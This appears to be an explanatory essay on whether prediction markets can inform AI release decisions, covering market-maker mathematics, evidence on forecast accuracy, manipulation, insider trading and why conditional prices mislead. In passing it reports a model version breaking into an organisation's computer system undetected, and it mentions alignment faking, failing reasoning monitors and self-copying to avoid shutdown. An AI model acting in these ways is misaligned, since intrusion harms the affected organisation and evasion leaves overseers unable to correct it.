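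Conditional contracts connect the test result to the harm. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) describes a contract that pays $1 if both the condition and a second event happen, pays nothing if only the condition happens, and refunds the purchase price if the condition fails. Before the test, traders could buy a contract on a serious incident within six months, on condition that the result is clean. Its price would be a posterior probability of an incident, and the company couldn't adjust it after seeing the result.

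The prices also have to be consistent with each other. If a clean result trades at 0.90, an incident at 0.10, and an incident given a clean result at 0.04, then an incident given a failed test should trade at 0.64, because 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.64 = 0.10. If it trades at 0.30, a trader can make a guaranteed profit by correcting the prices.

Conditional markets could also forecast the results of evaluations that a company can't afford to run. *Information Markets, Decision Markets, Attention Markets, Action Markets*, a post by Scott on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes opening markets on what each of many possible literature reviews would find, then carrying out one at random. A company that could afford only one of 20 possible evaluations could do the same. Traders would have a reason to think about all 20, and the company would get a forecast for each.

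### Hanson's market maker

A market between three people stalls when nobody wants the other side of a trade. The economist Robin Hanson's solution is an automated market maker that always offers to buy or sell, using a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If it has sold y contracts that pay $1 when the claim is true and n that pay $1 when it is false, its cost function is

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

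A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of a contract on the claim being true is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The price is 0.50 when no contracts have been sold. The constant b sets the market's liquidity, meaning how much money it takes to move the price. The log-odds of the price are (y − n)/b, so doubling b doubles the number of contracts needed for the same price change.

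Suppose b is $100, the price is 0.10, and the engineer wants to move it to 0.02. This requires lowering the log-odds from −2.20 to −3.89, so she buys 169.5 contracts that pay if the claim is false. Under the cost function, she pays about $161 for them, an average of 95 cents each. She receives $169.50 if the claim is false, for a profit of about $8.50, and loses the $161 if it is true.

As Sun and colleagues show, a trader's profit or loss depends only on how much the trade changed the probability of what actually happened. If that probability was p before the trade and p′ after it, the trader gains

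b ln(p′/p).

This is the improvement in the logarithmic score, multiplied by b. The rule is therefore proper, and a trader who ignores later trades does best by moving the price to his or her real belief. An engineer who believes 0.02 expects these profits:

| She moves the price from 0.10 to | Profit if the claim is false | Loss if it is true | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $5.41 | $69 | $3.91 |
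| 0.02 | $8.52 | $161 | $5.13 |
| 0.01 | $9.53 | $230 | $4.73 |

The market's sponsor funds these profits. When traders' gains and losses are added up, the intermediate prices cancel out, so the sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last prices. If a yes/no market opens at 0.50 and the price of the correct answer ends at 1, the sponsor loses b ln 2, or $69 when b is $100. The sponsor can't lose more than this however many people trade. If L outcomes start at equal prices, the limit is b ln L. With the same b, a market with three contracts, on no failures, one or two failures, and three or more, would cost the sponsor at most $110.

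Opening the market at a more realistic price changes the most the sponsor can lose. If the market opens at 0.10, the sponsor loses at most $11 if the claim is false and at most $230 if it is true.

An expected profit of $5.13 is too little to pay someone to read a long system card. *How AI will save prediction markets* argues that in clinical trials, too, merely opening a market won't attract informed traders. To give the engineer an expected profit of $5,000 for a week's work, b would have to be about $97,500, and the sponsor could lose up to about $68,000 in a market that opened at 0.50. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the engineer would have to risk about $157,000 for her expected $5,000. Markets on improbable harms generally have this problem, because a trader who thinks the price is too high must risk much more than she could win.

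### How accurate are market prices?

Some of the best evidence comes from markets on whether published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, combined four projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Researchers first gave a probability for each finding in a survey, then traded contracts for up to two weeks through Hanson's market maker. They began with free tokens and could exchange their winnings for money. The comparison includes only people who did both, so it is a fair test of the two methods. A forecast of at least 0.50 counts as predicting success:

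| Project | Findings | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 28 | 23 |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| All | 103 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) |

The markets' advantage comes from seven findings, all in psychology. It nearly disappears when the probabilities themselves are compared with the outcomes. The correlation was 0.58 for the markets and 0.56 for the survey averages. The markets' Brier score was 0.192 (Gordon, 2019), while a forecaster who always said 0.50 would score 0.25.

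Both the markets and the surveys were too optimistic. The average market price was 0.63 and the average survey answer was 0.61, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Trading for money did not reduce this bias, so a company that used markets to assess safety would still need to recalibrate the prices.

Markets can also help decide what to test. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 findings would replicate. They announced beforehand that they would repeat the experiments with the 12 highest and 12 lowest final prices. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. They also repeated two of the other 17, chosen at random, and scaled up the payoffs on these. Otherwise, traders would have had no reason to bet on a finding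 likely to end with a middling price, because nobody would have tested it.

Prediction markets have a worse record on new hypotheses. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 researchers traded on 22 hypotheses in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and neither the markets nor the surveys performed well. Running a familiar benchmark on a slightly improved model is probably more like a replication, since traders can look at earlier results, whereas running a new kind of test on a new kind of agent is more like the DARPA experiments.

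Researchers have also compared markets with polls in which forecasters state probabilities. In the largest comparison, published in 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls covering 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. A company that already collects and scores its experts' forecasts may therefore gain little by adding a market.

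There is little evidence on how well prediction markets forecast AI questions. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) examined the two largest real-money platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, from January 2024 to March 2026. It excluded sports, most betting on cryptocurrency and similar topics, which left 6,797 markets that might be useful to somebody, of which 5,703 had resolved. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but shorter markets showed no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. Accuracy in the potentially useful markets improved until early 2025 and hasn't improved since.

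These results cover useful markets as a whole, so they don't show how accurate the AI markets were. There were only dozens of AI markets, with $25 million of trading, compared with $3.8 billion for markets on risks such as wars and bank failures. Most asked which company would have the top model on a certain date, and some resolved within a week, based on Arena, a ranking that uses users' votes. The author judged the AI markets too poor to inform any serious decision, though he has an interest in the comparison because he runs a firm that sells AI forecasts. He also found too few questions in common to compare the real-money platforms with Manifold, which uses play money, or with Metaculus, where people forecast without trading. An accuracy score for any of these sites is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on AI safety questions.

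### Choosing safety research with markets

The closest use to AI safety so far was in choosing research projects. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) announced markets for MARS 4.0, a training programme in Cambridge in which new researchers work with mentors. "Futarchy" is Hanson's name for making decisions with conditional markets. Geodesic, an AI safety startup, listed nine proposals in three groups and said it would run the highest-rated one in each group. Traders on Manifold had about two weeks to predict five outcomes for each proposal, assuming that Geodesic chose it:

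- The team publishes a post on the forum LessWrong within six months, and it gets at least 50 upvotes within a month.
- If there is a post, it gets at least 150 upvotes within a month.
- The team puts a paper online within nine months.
- If there is a paper, one of three leading machine learning conferences accepts it within six months.
- If there is a paper, other papers cite it at least ten times within a year.

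Geodesic averaged the five prices to rank the proposals. A commenter, Bolton Bailey, pointed out a flaw. Suppose one project has an 80% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Another has only a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to achieve both. The second project's three prices add up to 220, compared with 180 for the first, even though the first is twice as likely to end up with an accepted paper. Geodesic agreed that multiplying the probabilities would make more sense, but kept the average because it was easy to calculate and such cases seemed unlikely.

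The winning projects would study whether models that fake good behaviour in training keep their original goals, whether models can monitor their own internal probabilities, and whether models resist generalising beyond tasks that people can oversee. Geodesic cancelled all trades on the other six projects, so nobody will learn from these markets whether one of them would have done better.

Geodesic said work on the projects was due to start on 1 December 2025. The deadline for papers was therefore 1 September 2026, but a paper that appeared that day could still be collecting its ten citations a year later. When Geodesic announced the winners, it didn't say how much people had traded, which matters for judging how much thought went into the prices.

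Even complete results would need careful reading, because the highest of several noisy prices is likely to be too high. If each proposal's average price were typically off by 10 percentage points and the four proposals in the largest group were equally good, the winner's price would be about 10 points too high on average. This may also have happened at Optimism, a blockchain project that used conditional markets to choose grants. According to a comment on *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the markets appeared to predict that deposits in the funded applications would grow by about $239 million, but the deposits grew by about $31 million. The traders also had no details of how the projects would use the money.

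A conditional price can also mislead because it reflects both the effect of a decision and the reasons for it. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* discusses this criticism. If traders expect a company to release an agent only after it passes a strict private test, the price of an incident given release will be low. The company would be wrong to take that low price as a reason to skip the test. Making some choices at random, as Holzmeister and colleagues did, reduces this problem. JasonB, who helped run the MARS markets, decided against randomizing because the options were similar, the markets themselves made the decision and the mentors were trading in them.

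The five outcomes also measure attention and productivity more than safety. An important negative result, for example, might get few upvotes. Geodesic claimed only that these measures were good enough for an experiment, and they have the advantage that anyone can check them.

### Questions that can be resolved

A market needs rules, set in advance, for deciding its outcome, and many safety questions on Manifold have weak ones. *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should...* resolves on whether its creator thinks this work should be the field's focus, so traders are forecasting one person's opinion. *Will AGI create a consensus among experts...*, which asks about agreement on how to increase AI capabilities safely, has more careful rules. Its creator lists historical projects, such as the Apollo Program, to show how specific a plan must be, and will consult several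 AI models and discussions among experts. He still chooses the models, so traders have to predict his choice as well as what will happen.

Better questions name an observable event, a deadline and someone to check it, but each leaves out part of what the company wanted to know:

| What people want to know | A question that would resolve | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent behave safely? | Will it have a serious failure in 3,000 tasks that an outside evaluator draws and marks by 1 December? | Failures outside the test |
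| Will it do harm after release? | Will its developer report a deleted customer database to the regulator within 90 days of release? | Incidents that nobody detects or reports |
| Could it help develop a new weapon? | Will the developer's next system card say that the model has reached CB-2? | Whether the developer judged correctly |
| Does it have hidden harmful goals? | Will a named auditor publish evidence of such a goal by the end of next year? | Goals that the auditor misses |

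How a question about incidents resolves depends heavily on whether they are detected in time. For example, a market on whether a Claude model would break into a real organisation's computer system in the first half of 2026 would have resolved as "no" if it had closed at the end of June. An early version of Opus 4.6 had done this in January, but Anthropic didn't find out until August. People who bet on "yes" would have lost their money despite being right. Waiting longer to resolve the market would have helped.

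Questions about test results are the easiest to settle, especially if an outside evaluator fixes the tasks and marking rules before trading opens. Questions about a broad property of models also need a specific test. For example, JasonB has opened a market on which year chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble) will stop working. Traders can price this well only if they know which test result would count as failure.

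A prediction market on human extinction cannot work, however the question is worded. If extinction happened, buyers could not collect and sellers could not be made to pay, so the price would not measure the risk. A market can cover earlier warning signs, such as an evaluator's finding that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown. But learning whether an evaluator had found this would hardly have narrowed the gap between the two groups in the 2023 study. A precise price for a warning sign is of limited use if people disagree about what the sign means.

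## Why do prediction markets on AI safety fail?

Prediction markets do best on questions that resolve soon and that many people want to bet on. Whether a new AI agent will do serious harm is rarely that kind of question. The harm is unlikely and may be years away, and the people who know most about the risk work for the company that wants to release the agent.

### Thin markets

A thin market has so little money or so few traders that small trades move the price and errors go uncorrected. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 markets on Manifold, many of them about AI, and excluded any with fewer than ten traders. The average market still had only 27. Its total trading volume since opening was worth about $19, and its volume over the previous 24 hours about 25 cents, at the rate Manifold then used to convert its play money into charitable donations.

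At that pace, a price can be weeks out of date, because an automated market maker changes its price only when somebody trades. If the company in the running example published its 3,000 clean test tasks, the price should fall from 0.103 to 0.0057, but it would stay at 0.103 until somebody sold.

Long waits make this worse, because traders can't use their money elsewhere until the contract settles. A trader who gives a harm a probability of 0.01 should be glad to bet against it when the price is 0.03, since she would pay 97 cents for a contract that will almost certainly pay $1. But if she has to wait ten years, a bond paying 4% a year would turn the same 97 cents into $1.44. Ignoring fees and risk, these are the prices she would leave alone:

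| Time until the market resolves | Lowest price she would leave alone | Highest price she would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.0099 | 0.020 |
| 1 year | 0.0096 | 0.048 |
| 3 years | 0.0089 | 0.12 |
| 10 years | 0.0068 | 0.33 |

The range extends much further above 0.01 than below it, so the prices of rare events can stay too high. This is a serious problem for a company with a release threshold of 0.01. In a one-year market, even if every trader believed the probability was 0.001, none would have a reason to correct a price of 0.03. Fees widen the range. Manifold charged 5% on withdrawals from its short-lived cash markets, so a trader who deposited 97 cents and won $1 would have taken home 95 cents.

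The usual answer is to subsidise the market. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests adding $1 million of liquidity to each of 100 questions about AI on Polymarket. With Hanson's market maker, a sponsor willing to lose up to $1 million on a market that opens at 0.50 could set the liquidity constant b at about $1.44 million. If the price were 0.10, the engineer who believes the probability is 0.02 could expect to make about $74,000 by moving the price to 0.02, which would pay for a lot of research.

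However, she would have to put up about $2.3 million. If the market took a year to resolve, she would give up about $93,000 in interest at 4%, which is more than her expected profit. A larger subsidy wouldn't help, because it would raise her stake and her profit in the same proportion. She would do best to stop trading when the price reached about 0.058, whatever the size of b.

Paying interest on traders' stakes deals with this directly, and it costs a platform little if the platform can invest the deposits. The same post mentions 4% interest on a market about the 2028 US presidential election. Together, interest and a subsidy could probably make a one-year market on a moderately rare harm worth consulting, but subsidising 100 questions could cost $100 million. The post's author, whose organisation Sentinel forecasts large-scale catastrophes, thinks that funding a few forecasting groups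 would achieve more for less money.

### Manipulation

When DARPA planned a market on geopolitical events in 2003, the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulation could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". An AI company that wants to release a model has an obvious interest in creating a false sense of security about it.

Suppose the price of a contract on serious harm is 0.40, an executive privately thinks that probability is right, and b is $100. If she pushes the price down to 0.05, she will lose about $208 if the harm happens and gain about $46 if it doesn't, an expected loss of about $56. With b at $97,500, the level that made a week's research worthwhile for the engineer in the previous section, her expected loss is about $54,000, which is still small compared with the value of a model release.

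A company may need to move the price only slightly to meet a release threshold. If the threshold is 0.01, a trader who believes the probability is 0.015 could move the price from 0.015 to 0.009 at an expected loss of 17 cents when the liquidity parameter b is $100, or about $164 when b is $97,500.

Defenders of markets reply that other traders will push the price back and take the manipulator's money. If those traders restored the price to 0.40, the executive would have to spend another $56 to lower it again. This defence depends on how quickly traders react, and experiments on this have produced very different results.

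In a study published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the bets' effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election and found that prices soon returned close to their earlier levels.

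Laboratory experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether manipulators can distort prediction markets. In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders extra for pushing the price up. The other traders allowed for this, and prices were about as accurate as in markets without manipulators. But in 2013, Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could mislead people who relied on it. An AI company with a release at stake would be more like the manipulators in the later experiment.

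Rasooly and Rozzi's own field experiment is much larger than the earlier ones. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose whether to raise the price in each of their 817 markets by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points or leave it alone. No push cost more than about $2. They then compared the average price in the markets they had raised with the average in those they had lowered:

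| Time after the trades | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 percentage points |
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. A follow-up in 110 markets that used currency convertible to dollars found a broadly similar pattern over about a week.

Prediction markets on AI safety probably fail partly because traders treat the price as evidence. A trader who thinks a harm has a probability of 0.10 and sees a price of 0.15 may decide that other people know something she doesn't, and raise her estimate. Traders in a market on a new AI agent have little evidence besides the price. Racetrack bettors probably agree more about the odds because they see many races, which would make them harder to mislead.

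The effects of manipulation faded faster in markets with more traders. After a week, 33% of the distortion had disappeared in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in markets with fewer. The distortion also seemed to fade faster when the same question appeared on Metaculus (47% compared with 23%), although the evidence for this is weaker.

The experiment tested only small pushes to the price, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large ones would be less convincing. Traders would probably be suspicious of a sudden fall from 0.40 to 0.05, but probably not of a fall from 0.015 to 0.009, which could be enough to change a release decision. Averaging the price over a week would help little if distortions last for months. Publishing an independent forecast next to the price seems more promising, because it gives traders another source of information, as Metaculus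 may have done.

Manipulators can also profit by spreading false information. *What are prediction markets?* gives the example of a group that buys election contracts at 40 cents, spreads false rumours and sells at 70 cents, for a profit of 75%. In an AI market, a faked transcript of an agent deleting a customer's files could move the price in the same way, and a subsidy would let the group buy more contracts before the price rose.

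### Insiders

An AI company's employees know things about its models that outsiders can't find out, and a prediction market gives them a reason to reveal what they know. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that this would help the public and policymakers follow what is happening inside AI companies, but warns that dangerous information could leak.

Some employees do seem to be trading, but the known cases involve business news rather than safety. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 after investigating the use of confidential information on prediction markets. The analytics firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events across 60 digital wallets. Thirteen new wallets staked over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched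 its web browser. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* explains that Unusual Whales looked at signs such as a wallet's age and trading history, so some of these traders may have just been lucky.

In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The office alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used a confidential internal tool to place about $2.75 million of Google-related bets on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

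The law is still developing. In October 2026, a judge in the same federal court let a similar prosecution proceed against a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Commodity Exchange Act covers trading on misappropriated information. She left open for trial whether the contracts were "swaps", the type of financial contract at issue under the Act. The Google engineer is also charged under that Act.

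Platforms and regulators have also responded. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi suspended a video editor for two years and fined him $20,000 for trading about $4,000 on his employer's videos. In November 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator for these markets, replaced temporary exemptions with permanent reporting rules. Seward & Kissel, a law firm, says the proposed rules covered each customer's occupation and employer, partly to help detect insider trading. Some of the final requirements won't apply until July 2027 at the earliest, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*.

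A safety researcher who bets on what she saw in a confidential test could lose her job and perhaps face prosecution. The threat of these penalties protects other traders and the company's secrets, but it also deters the people whose trades would be most informative.

Allowing insiders to trade freely would also create a problem, because it would drive outsiders away. For example, a contract might be worth 10 cents on public information, in a market where half of all traders are insiders who know the answer and the rest buy and sell equally often. Insiders buy only when the contract will pay out, so someone who offers to sell it has to charge 25 cents to break even. Outsiders won't pay 25 cents for something they value at 10, so they leave. A subsidised market maker would keep trading, but its sponsor would be paying the insiders.

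Insiders may also be able to change the outcome. *What are prediction markets?* describes the basketball player Jontay Porter, whose associates bet that he would get fewer than 4.5 rebounds in a game. He got three, claimed an injury and left the court. *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* points out that the reward is greatest for unlikely events, since someone who brings about an event priced at 1% can earn 100 times their stake.

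Subsidies increase this reward. If a contract on a serious incident trades at 0.01 and b is $97,500, an employee who is certain she can cause the incident could make up to about $449,000. An employee who is certain she can hide any incident until the market closes could make only about $980, but she may already have other reasons to hide it.

A reader of *What are prediction markets?* replied that critics should compare how much sabotage actually occurs with the value of the information, and that market design can reduce sabotage. An internal market seems the best design for a safety question. The company could authorise employees to trade on confidential test results, with small stakes. It should exclude anyone who runs the tests, marks them or decides whether an incident counts. But outsiders would have to trust the company to publish the price even when it was inconvenient.

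### Contracts that cannot pay

A market on human extinction can't pay its winners, and markets on smaller catastrophes have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the probability of an AI disaster is 0.05, with 0.02 for one that leaves the financial system working and 0.03 for one that doesn't. Traders care only about outcomes in which winning bets can be paid, so the price should be 0.02/0.97, or about 0.021, which is less than half the real risk.

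A reader of *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* objected to prediction markets on whether a tenth of humanity will die, arguing that the price would leave out by far the most likely cause. The reader had also seen people bet against extinction because they would either win or be dead. Such bets lower the price without providing any information about the risk.

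Vague rules cause trouble even if everybody survives. If a contract pays when a judge decides that an agent has "behaved dangerously", its price reflects the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's behaviour:

price = q × P(judge says yes if it did) + (1 − q) × P(judge says yes if it didn't),

where q is the probability that the agent really behaves dangerously. Say q is 0.05, and the judge says yes to 60% of real cases and 10% of false alarms. The price is then 0.125, and about three-quarters of it comes from false alarms. If the real risk doubled to 0.10, the price would rise only to 0.15. A trader could make more money by studying the judge than by studying the agent.

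This matters on Manifold because users create and settle most of the markets themselves. Larger platforms have similar disputes. In 2025, Polymarket users traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Several news organisations described his outfit at a NATO summit as a suit, but the market resolved to "no". Whether an AI system is "aligned" is far more open to argument than whether an outfit is a suit.

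Replacing the vague question with a precise one about a test result or an incident report removes most of the judge's influence. The precise question also resolves sooner, so money is tied up for less time, and it provides a record of accuracy. But a company that knows which incidents count can concentrate on preventing or reclassifying those, and a list of warning signs can omit a danger nobody has thought of.

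A warning sign is more useful if somebody has agreed in advance how to respond. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests that a funder could promise to release $100 million for defence after an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion of damage, or earlier if a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%. This can work even if people disagree about how likely the attack is.

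However, the forecast shouldn't be a market price alone. With a $1 million subsidy, someone who believed the probability was 0.03 could push the price from there to 0.05 at an expected cost of about $7,000, which is very little for an organisation hoping to receive some of the $100 million. A funder could pay only if the price agreed with an independent panel's forecast.

### Why a conditional price can mislead

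In a conditional market on whether an incident will occur if a company releases an agent, the price also reflects the company's reasons for releasing it, which can distort the price substantially.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be sound or flawed. The company runs a private test and releases the agent only if it passes. Otherwise, customers keep using an older one.

| | Sound agent | Flawed agent |
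|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the test | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a serious incident if released | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a serious incident if customers keep the older agent | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Nine in ten released agents are sound, so a contract on an incident given release should trade at

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.048.

The contract given no release should trade at 0.06. This price and the price given release are both accurate forecasts, but only under the company's current policy. If the company released the agent without looking at the test, the chance of an incident would be 0.16, nearly three times the risk from keeping the older agent. Yet comparing the two prices suggests that releasing the agent would slightly reduce the risk.

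Traders' incentives get worse if the market price determines whether the agent is released. An engineer who knows that the agent is flawed would buy contracts that pay out if it is released and causes an incident, and her purchases would raise the price. If the price rises enough to stop the release, the market cancels her trades and she earns nothing for being right.

Randomising some decisions addresses both problems. The company could promise to settle one release decision in 20 by tossing a coin, cancel the trades on all the others, and multiply the payouts on the remaining trades by 20. Because a coin toss doesn't depend on the private test, the price given release would be 0.16. The engineer would also have a reason to trade, since the coin toss might still lead to the agent's release after she had pushed the price up.

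The drawback is that the company would sometimes release an agent that had failed its test. In this example, the chance of an incident is 0.11 if the company decides by coin flip and 0.054 if it follows the test. Randomising one decision in 20 would therefore cause about one extra serious incident in every 360 decisions. That might be acceptable if the incidents involve deleted files, but no company should use a coin flip to decide whether to release a model that could help build a weapon.

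Traders would also have to believe that the company would follow the result of the coin toss. If it secretly overruled the result for the agents that worried it most, the bias would return. A company that made five major releases a year would toss the coin only once every four years on average, so traders would wait about that long for a market that counted.

A safer remedy is to publish the test result before trading ends. If everybody knows that the agent passed, 0.048 is the right estimate of the risk of releasing it. This works only if the company can publish everything that affects its decision, and it may not be able to publish the details of a biological test.

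The company could also randomise on a smaller scale, by giving the agent to a random 1% of customers and comparing their incident rate with that of customers who kept the older one. This would measure the effect directly, and a market could forecast the result. But it would work only for harms frequent enough to appear in a small group, and only if the agent couldn't do much damage during the trial.

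### Compared with scored expert panels

A panel of experts whose probabilities are scored avoids some of these failures and shares others:

| Problem | Prediction market | Scored expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Errors stay unless someone can profit from correcting them | The organiser can pay people to answer and update |
| Manipulation | Anyone with enough money can move the price | Each expert's weight is limited, but the organiser chooses the experts |
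| Inside information | Trading may be illegal or may reward sabotage | Employees can answer with permission, but may protect their employer |
| Questions that never resolve | No one can collect | Experts can still answer, but no one can score them against the truth |
| Effects of a decision | The price reflects why the company acts | The organiser can ask about the effect directly, but can score only what happens |

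An expert panel would cost about as much as a market. Paying 16 experts $5,000 each for a week's work would come to $80,000, while the sponsor of a market that offered the engineer the same expected profit could lose $68,000. But the panellists wouldn't have to risk their own money.

A panel is also harder for one dishonest participant to manipulate. If 16 experts all put the probability at 0.40 but one of them reports 0.001, the logarithmic pool falls only to 0.31 and the median doesn't change. The larger danger is that the company will choose experts who already agree with it. An outside body could choose them instead, but it might leave out the people who know the model best.

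On questions that never resolve, a panel's main advantage is that experts can at least explain their answers. Reciprocal scoring can encourage them to answer carefully, but it also discourages informed dissent. Even ordinary scores can distort behaviour if experts care about them. *What are prediction markets?*, written by a former top-25 forecaster on Metaculus, recommends sites without money as a safer alternative. A reader objected that rewards such as status could cause the same problems. They probably could, but a higher place on a leaderboard seems a much weaker motive for sabotage than $449,000.

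A scored panel therefore looks like the better default for release decisions, especially when the harms are rare or distant. A market's main advantage is that it is open to people the organiser wouldn't have thought to ask. This helps most on questions that get a clear answer within weeks, such as how many of 3,000 test tasks an agent will fail. A company could run a small internal market on those questions and invite employees who did well to join the panel.
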